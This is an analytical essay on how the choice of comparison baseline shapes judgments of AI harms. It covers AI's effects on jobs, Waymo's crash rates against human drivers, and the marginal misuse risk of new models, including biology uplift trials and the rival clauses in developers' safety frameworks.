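The Yale team measures change in the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, which it calculates monthly from a national survey. If a workforce of 40 clerks, 30 nurses and 30 builders becomes 36 clerks, 32 nurses and 32 builders, the differences of 4, 2 and 2 add up to 8. Half of that is 4, so 4 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. If the index rises faster than it did in earlier periods, the mix is changing faster.

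After 33 months, the occupational mix had changed only marginally faster than in the earlier periods, the researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes them as saying that the faster change "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce". They also found that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed occupations. Little seems to have changed since that 2025 analysis. Fortune reported in early 2026 that a new Yale report still described "stability, not major disruption", and Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* gave much the same account in June.

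The Yale researchers say that their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. The Stanford figures suggest how large a change it could miss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If 11 percent of those exposed young workers left the workforce, it would shrink by about 0.6 percent. Ordinary survey fluctuations could easily hide a change that size, and if employers replaced them with older workers in the same occupations, the index wouldn't change at all.

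The Yale index also doesn't measure changes in pay or in what people do at work. Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter on the subject, argues that AI has changed work in ways that such tools can't detect. He may be right, but if nobody can measure a change, its absence from the index is not evidence for or against it.

Computers and the internet took decades to transform workplaces, so they had fairly small effects in their first three years. Small early effects from AI are consistent with a slow transformation, a sudden one later, or very little change. The historical comparison is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it is also much weaker evidence about employment in 2035.

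Whether AI will follow the same path depends on what slowed the earlier technologies. The Yale researchers think AI will face the same delays because companies need time to invest, retrain and satisfy regulators. They point out that law, finance and medicine have been slow to adopt it, and that radiologists are busier and better paid than ever even though AI can outperform doctors. But they acknowledge that a company can start using a new model immediately, without buying machines or laying cables. In data from the AI company Anthropic, 77 percent of the tasks that businesses ran by connecting their own software to its models were automation, compared with about half or less of chatbot use. If that kind of use spreads quickly, the early years of the internet will be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

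### Bank tellers, weavers and factory towns

People who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys often mention bank tellers. The economist David Autor noted in 2015 that the number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread across the country. James Bessen, another economist, explained that cash machines let a bank run a branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling.

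Whether bank tellers look like a case of job loss depends on the end date and the comparison. After 2010, as customers moved to banking online and on their phones, the number of tellers fell by over a third. Even between 1980 and 2010, the number of tellers grew by only 10 percent, while total US employment grew by about 40 percent. If we measure the shortfall from keeping pace, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, tellers ended that period about 21 percent short of total employment growth, slightly worse than young workers in exposed jobs today. By this measure, the standard example of a machine that didn't destroy jobs would count as a warning sign. Looser banking laws also contributed to the growth in branches, so cash machines don't explain all of it.

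AI resembles the cash machine if it takes over part of a job and customers want much more of the service once it is cheaper. The analogy fails if AI can also do the tasks that workers would move into, as happened to tellers with mobile banking. Some evidence supports each case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task itself from those in which it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The analogy may therefore suit some occupations and not others.

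The Industrial Revolution is a popular baseline among both optimists and pessimists. Optimists can reasonably say that it worked out in the end, and pessimists that it was a disaster for those who lived through it. By 1900 British workers were much better off than their great-grandparents had been. But according to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60 before wages in general began to catch up, and by then power looms had taken most of the handloom weavers' trade.

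People who class AI with steam and electricity argue that it is useful almost everywhere and will lead to products and jobs nobody can yet name. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that past transitions, including the one to information technology, eventually brought higher employment and real wages, though some workers gained more than others. Critics of the comparison argue that people could still earn a living by thinking when machines replaced muscle, but AI competes with them at that too. The strength of this objection depends on how much AI will eventually be able to do, which we can't learn from the history of earlier technologies.

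Import competition from China is a gloomier comparison. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that it eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was less than 2 percent of national employment, but the losses fell heavily on towns that made furniture, clothes or toys, and many of those towns still hadn't recovered years later. Spread evenly over the 12 years, the losses would come to about 0.4 percent of workers in any 33-month period, so Yale's index would barely have registered them despite the lasting damage to many towns.

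AI could have a similar effect if it does certain people's work cheaply and they can't find other work. But exposed jobs are less concentrated in particular places than furniture factories were. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell in every region, with declines ranging from about 7 percent in the South to 21 percent in the West. An office worker in a large city can also look for other work without moving, which a machinist in a factory town often couldn't. Imports take sales from American firms, while AI may help those firms expand. The comparison is more useful for showing that national totals can hide losses than for predicting AI's effects.

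AI shares some features with each of these cases, so a prediction based on history depends on which case is used for comparison. This is the reference class problem. The outcome for tellers depended on demand for branches, and the outcome for factory towns depended on the lack of other employers nearby. An economist can study demand and alternative employers for a particular occupation today, which will probably be more informative than judging whether AI is "like" the steam engine.

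### What people fear and what has happened to them

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, according to a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov. Older people were more likely to expect this than younger ones. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which over 70 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62 percent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

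Far fewer people say they have lost a job to AI themselves. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether this had happened to them since 2023, and about 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it.

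These polls are compatible because one kind covers the country's future and the other covers a person's own past. Dixon's question also misses the group of most concern in the Stanford study, because people who were never offered a job can't report losing it. And people often don't know why they lost a job, since an employer may have blamed AI for an ordinary cut, or cut a job because of AI without saying so.

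Even the 3 percent can seem large or small, depending on the baseline. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 3 percent is nearly 5 million people, which sounds alarming on its own. But American employers lay off or fire over 1.5 million people in a typical month, or more than 60 million over the three and a half years that the question covers. The 5 million would be at most about 8 percent of that total.

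In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais).

Warnings about job losses may not change what people want governments to do. *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, describes three survey experiments in which American workers read about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments took place before ChatGPT, when the threat may have seemed remote.

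Telling people what a threat resembles is different from telling them how large it is. People may conclude that the government can wait to act if they hear that AI is like the internet, but may want help for the workers it hits first if they hear that it is like Chinese imports.

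## Self-driving cars compared with human drivers

The comparison baseline for crashes is more developed than for any other AI harm. A self-driving car does the same job as a human driver on the same streets, and American police, insurers and road agencies have counted human drivers' crashes and the miles they drive for decades. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving self-driving cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

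Most of the evidence is about Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. It publishes how far its cars drive, while its competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

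| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimate. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent, and even an 85 percent reduction would be a large improvement.

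### Building the human benchmark

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, set out the company's method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). They used public police records and mileage estimates so that others could repeat the calculation.

An easy mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would conclude that a robotaxi exactly as safe as a human driver was over 70 percent more dangerous.

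Differences in crash reporting are harder to correct for. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about any crash that caused damage, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone. One estimate is that 60 percent of crashes that only damage property are never reported to police, and another is 84 percent. Correcting for this would mean multiplying the police figure by 2.5 under the first estimate and by more than 6 under the second. Waymo therefore leaves minor crashes out of its headline figures.

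The injury benchmark still includes a correction for the 32 percent of human injury crashes that police are assumed to miss. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The other two rows of the table have no such correction.

The choice of city can matter more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its rate is therefore 90 percent below the benchmark in San Francisco but 71 percent below it in Phoenix, mostly because human drivers' crash rates differ between the cities. Within each city, Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most.

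The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US death rate per mile is 2.7 times as high on other roads as on freeways. Including freeway miles would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo's cars have done most of their driving.

Waymo doesn't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, which probably makes its cars look worse. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for its fleet as for the average human driver, and crash rates are generally higher at night.

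### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, handled the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Their answer was yes or maybe for only 22 percent of the crashes.

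Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, a reduction almost the same as in Waymo's own figures.

The results agree less closely in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only a 35 percent reduction in all police-reportable crashes. They put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it requires readers to trust more of the company's modelling.

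The 35 percent may also be too low, because some Californian police forces don't pass on all their records of crashes without injuries. In the IIHS data, 53 percent of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, as we would expect if many minor crashes were missing from the San Francisco data.

Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. These are its figures for crashes with injuries, over 271.3 million miles:

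| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The intersection result is well established. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already found a 96 percent reduction over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

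Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because a robotaxi can't stop someone else from driving into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often, and that reduction could be due to chance.

### Criticisms and replies

Waymo supplies the mileage, reports the crashes and employs the people who designed the benchmark. It also publishes the data behind its results, and its researchers worked with people from IIHS and universities to write a checklist for such studies (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, in *RAVE checklist*). The IIHS study is a useful check on the analysis, but it relies on the same mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote.

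Companies may describe their self-driving cars' crashes too favourably. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read companies' accounts of crashes involving several operators. In 26 of these crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them from the written accounts.

Another criticism is that many robotaxis are empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 66 percent of comparable crashes involving human drivers and 28 percent of those involving driverless cars. Leaving out empty cars raised the second figure to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. (Trips with passengers may differ in other ways, such as speed and route.)

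Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a strong reply to the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury can be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic.

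Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Suppose a woman takes a five-mile robotaxi ride instead of driving herself, and the car drives another five miles empty. At Waymo's average rate, those ten miles are about 64 percent less likely to involve an injury crash than her own five-mile drive would have been. The reduction is 82 percent if only the miles with her aboard are counted. If she would otherwise have walked or stayed at home, the ride adds all ten miles to traffic.

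The results also may not apply to other places or companies. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and none of the cities in its data gets much snow. Crash rates leave out harms that don't involve a collision, such as when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of having none.

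American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet with the same death rate would average three deaths in 300 million miles and would have about a 5 percent chance of none (*e*⁻³). So if a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), but got 275 million miles because they used a slightly higher human rate.

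Waymo said earlier this year that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace it passed 300 million miles in August 2026 and had driven about 360 million by early December. Its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo wasn't to blame, but the figures for human drivers also include those who weren't at fault, so a fair comparison has to count the crash.

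Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. However, its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so the three or so crashes in that category by June limit how many can have been fatal. (Waymo leaves out cases for which it hasn't obtained a police report.)

One death per 100 million miles is also the wrong human rate for this purpose. It counts people killed, not vehicles involved, and it includes freeways. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on other roads, or about 2.2 per 100 million. The table shows how far a fleet must drive, given its number of fatal crashes, to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than each baseline:

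| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 140 million |
| 1 | 470 million | 220 million |
| 2 | 630 million | 290 million |
| 3 | 780 million | 350 million |

The right-hand column is the better match. By that column, Waymo had driven far enough by June if it had been in one fatal crash, but not quite far enough if it had been in two. Its fatal crash rate is probably lower than that of human drivers on similar roads, but the evidence is much weaker than for injuries.

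Showing that a self-driving fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers is easier than showing how much lower it is. If a fleet were 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would probably need to drive over 10 billion miles to show this from deaths alone.

Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute for deaths in the meantime because they are about ten times as common. But according to the 2025 benchmark study, a good record in minor crashes may not predict a good record in severe ones, because fatal crashes more often involve pedestrians, single vehicles or vehicles travelling in opposite directions. Waymo does very well on pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

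### Which driver, which car, or no car at all

Waymo and IIHS both use the average driver as their baseline, which is right for asking whether robotaxis make a city's current traffic safer. A regulator who adopts it would allow self-driving cars once they clearly beat that average. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But one bad crash can end a company's programme. Uber's programme closed after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's closed after a car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

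Human ride-hail drivers do work closer to that of robotaxis, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses them as the baseline. But California has no standard rules for what ride-hail companies must report, so minor crashes are probably missing from the data.

The average human crash rate also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Scanlon's 2025 study cites an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that holds for injury crashes, Waymo's reduction is about 73 percent compared with these drivers, rather than 82 percent compared with the average. The gap between careful and average drivers is probably larger for deaths, since drunk drivers are involved in about three in ten US road deaths.

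A regulator who chose the careful driver as the baseline would look at individual crashes as well as totals. Federal investigators are examining how a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. If a careful driver would have avoided the child, the company should fix the fault even if its cars hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues consider both baselines legitimate and say that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

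The newest human-driven cars are a tougher baseline than the average car because they have better safety aids. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than those in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Using the newer cars as the baseline barely changes the result, though cars from those years are no longer new. The newer-car baseline is more useful for comparing policies. By Waymo's figures, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these make up about a quarter of all crashes. A government could prevent about one crash in eight by getting that equipment into every car, without waiting for robotaxis to spread.

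Buses and trains are a much tougher baseline than human drivers. The economist Ian Savage calculated in 2013 that 7.3 people died in American cars and light trucks per billion miles travelled by drivers and passengers, compared with 0.43 on passenger trains and 0.11 on buses. If robotaxis cut the car figure by 80 percent, their passengers would still be about 13 times as likely to die per mile as bus passengers. These figures are old and leave out pedestrians, but the gap is very large. A city that wants to reduce deaths on a limited budget should compare robotaxis with better bus services as well as with human drivers, at least on routes where a bus is practical.

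### How safe people want the cars to be

Experiments partly support Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who complained in a statement on the IIHS study that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless but accept the deaths human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu gave 499 people descriptions of different levels of traffic risk. Some people judged whether the risk was acceptable from self-driving cars, and others judged the same risk from human-driven cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half the participants hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's.

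Waymo's cars would meet the lower standard for injury crashes, since an 82 percent reduction makes them between five and six times as safe as human drivers. No company could soon prove that it met the higher standard for deaths. To show a rate of one death per 10 billion miles, a company would have to drive 30 billion miles without a death, which would take about 144 years at 4 million miles a week.

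In three experiments with 4,566 people, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan identified two reasons for such demands. People distrust decisions by algorithms, and they think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't appeal to them. Both attitudes were hard to change, and the researchers suggested that promoters of self-driving cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

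In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 88 percent of an American group and 77 percent of a Swedish one thought they were safer than the median driver in their group, though only half can be. Most drivers can still be safer than the mean, because a small number of reckless people cause far more than their share of crashes. A sober, attentive driver who doubts that an "82 percent reduction" applies to her is therefore partly right, even if she overestimates her skill.

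People may also judge individual crashes against a perfect car. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues told participants about crashes that were another driver's fault. Participants still held the makers of the self-driving cars more liable than the human side in the same position, apparently because they imagined ways the self-driving car could have avoided the crash. People can almost always imagine such ways, so a company can't meet this standard just by making cars that drive more safely than humans.

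All these studies asked about imaginary cars or crashes, and what people demand in a survey may not predict what they do. Waymo completed over 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, so many people evidently find its cars safe enough to use. The number of rides doesn't measure what pedestrians and other drivers would accept, and people tend to demand more safety when someone else imposes a risk on them.

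## The risk a new model adds compared with what people can already do

A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads gives a would-be attacker little help if a library book has the same explanation. Arguments about AI misuse therefore often depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do without it. The estimate of that risk can change a great deal depending on whether the model is compared with a library, a search engine or last year's model.

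### Six steps for open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed marginal risk as the test for open models. These are models whose developers let people download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Once people have copies, the developer can't take them back, see what users do with them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Those are good reasons to worry, but they don't show how much harm an open model adds to what people could do with web search or a closed model. To find out, an analyst should:

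1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The main argument for the steps is that people who skip some of them talk past each other. One researcher shows that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another replies that the information is already on the internet. Both can be right. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They didn't conclude that those studies were wrong, only that they weren't enough to show an increase in risk. (They weren't enough to show that the risk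 was low, either.)

The steps don't always favour open models. People could make fake sexual images with Photoshop long before AI, but open models let people with no skill make them of a particular person, and there are already many victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged this added risk considerable. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too.

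That second verdict depended on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence, which is now much less safe to assume. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra isn't an open model, but a judgment of marginal risk from 2024 needs redoing.

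### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model, deny it to others and compare the results. Several research teams have done this for biology.

In OpenAI's study, published in early 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions relevant to biological threats. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

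Anthropic's trials in 2025 suggested a larger effect. People who drafted a mock plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. It also notes that earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

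Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That overall figure is puzzling because the researchers describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of problems as the most extreme case. The 4.16 may be a ratio of odds. A rise from 20 to 51 percent correct multiplies the odds by 4.16 but the score by only about 2.5.

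All these participants worked on paper or at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on tasks that required skills relevant to making viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with some safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

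This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the group with models to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

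Both 2026 papers compared people who had models with people who had only the internet, so the baseline doesn't explain why one found a large effect and the other a small one. The difference probably comes from the type of task. Participants in the laboratory found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone than by reading instructions. Both papers used models from mid-2025, so their results are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 add.

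Even a ratio of 1.4 could matter if the harm is large enough. If an attack that kills a million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 400 expected deaths a year. A laboratory trial can't provide an estimate of added deaths because it doesn't measure how many people would try an attack, whether they could get materials or whether someone would stop them.

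### What the control group can use

None of these trials compared a new model with an older one. To see how much that would matter, suppose 36 percent of novices complete a harmless test task with a new model. Other novices try the same task with different kinds of help:

| What the control group can use | Control group's success | New model's success, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | 10% | 3.6 times as high |
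| The internet and last year's model | 30% | 1.2 times as high |
| The internet and an expert adviser | 40% | 10% lower |

A newspaper could report the first row as "AI more than triples novices' success", and the company could report the second as "new model adds little". The first row shows what AI models have added altogether, and the second shows what this release adds for someone who already has last year's model. The third is relevant to a group that can already hire a biologist, but that group would probably use the biologist and the model together, so a good trial would also test that combination.

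The control group also affects how many people a trial needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, researchers would need about 40 people per group if the success rates were 10 and 36 percent, but about 960 per group if they were 30 and 36 percent. A company that tested its new model against its old one with 50 people in each group would most likely find no significant difference, even if every new model made novices a fifth more successful than the last.

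Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the expert baseline. They had expert scores for four sets of problems, and novices using models beat the experts on three. The experts could use the internet but not AI. A model can therefore replace some of an expert's knowledge, at least on test problems. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues, so they were a weaker baseline than an adviser who works with someone for weeks.

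The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The measured benefit therefore depends partly on how well people use the models, and it could grow with practice even if nobody releases a better model.

### Clauses about rivals

Marginal risk also affects what AI companies promise. The largest ones publish frameworks that define dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

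The promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't guarantee much, because the rival may have no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is more important, but whether OpenAI meets it depends on the baseline. If OpenAI includes the rival's model in the baseline, almost any similar model will seem to add little risk.

OpenAI uses a different baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't lower the risk level of OpenAI's model, though it can lead OpenAI to require less protection.

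Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly combines two baselines. Google defines dangerous levels of misuse capability relative to a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can use the same argument to justify weaker protection of a model's weights against theft. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on this reasoning.

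Anthropic used to commit to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also warned that the company might revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic can't promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself.

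Anthropic has stricter rules than Google about when it can use the marginal-risk argument. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total.

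Rivals can also make Anthropic more cautious. It promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It makes a similar promise for cases where all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it still thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. OpenAI's clause may change too. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework.

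### How small steps add up

If each company compares its new model with the models already available, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe starts at 100 units, and five successive models each add 20 percent to the risk left by the last:

| Model | Risk after release | Increase since the last model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 20% | 20% |
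| Second | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 249 | 20% | 149% |

Suppose the risk starts at 100 units and five models are released in turn, each raising the risk by 20 percent over the level before its release. A company that refused to release any model that added more than 25 percent would release all five, and the risk would end up about 2.5 times as high as it started. The fifth model would add about 41 units, twice as much as the first.

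Nobody has shown that real models add risk in this way. The total risk could level off once people can get all the help they can use, or fall if defenders benefit more than attackers. But a company that limits only the risk each new model adds has no way to limit the total.

The same problem can arise even when models don't improve. If three companies offer equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, because attackers would switch to the other two. The three marginal effects add up to almost zero, yet withdrawing all three models might remove most of the risk.

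Companies can reply that each of them controls only its own model. If an attacker can already download an equivalent model, withholding one inconveniences honest users and protects hardly anyone. Anthropic goes further, arguing that a pause by careful developers could make the world less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would then determine the pace of development.

This is a good argument when the alternatives are equivalent, but they often aren't. A model that needs expensive hardware and technical skill isn't equivalent to a free app. Even a very similar model can help an attacker who uses it to check another model's answers, as participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could. If an equivalent won't arrive for six months, withholding the first model gives defenders that time to prepare.

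A company also has to predict what its rivals would do if it didn't release its model. Because it wants to sell the model, it has an obvious motive to predict that somebody else would release one anyway. Its own release might also push rivals to hurry, and will become part of the baseline they use to justify their next models.

The reply is much weaker when a government makes it. A law can cover all three companies at once, so the government should compare a world with all three models to a world without them, or to one where all three have better safeguards.

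### Fixed dates and limits on total risk

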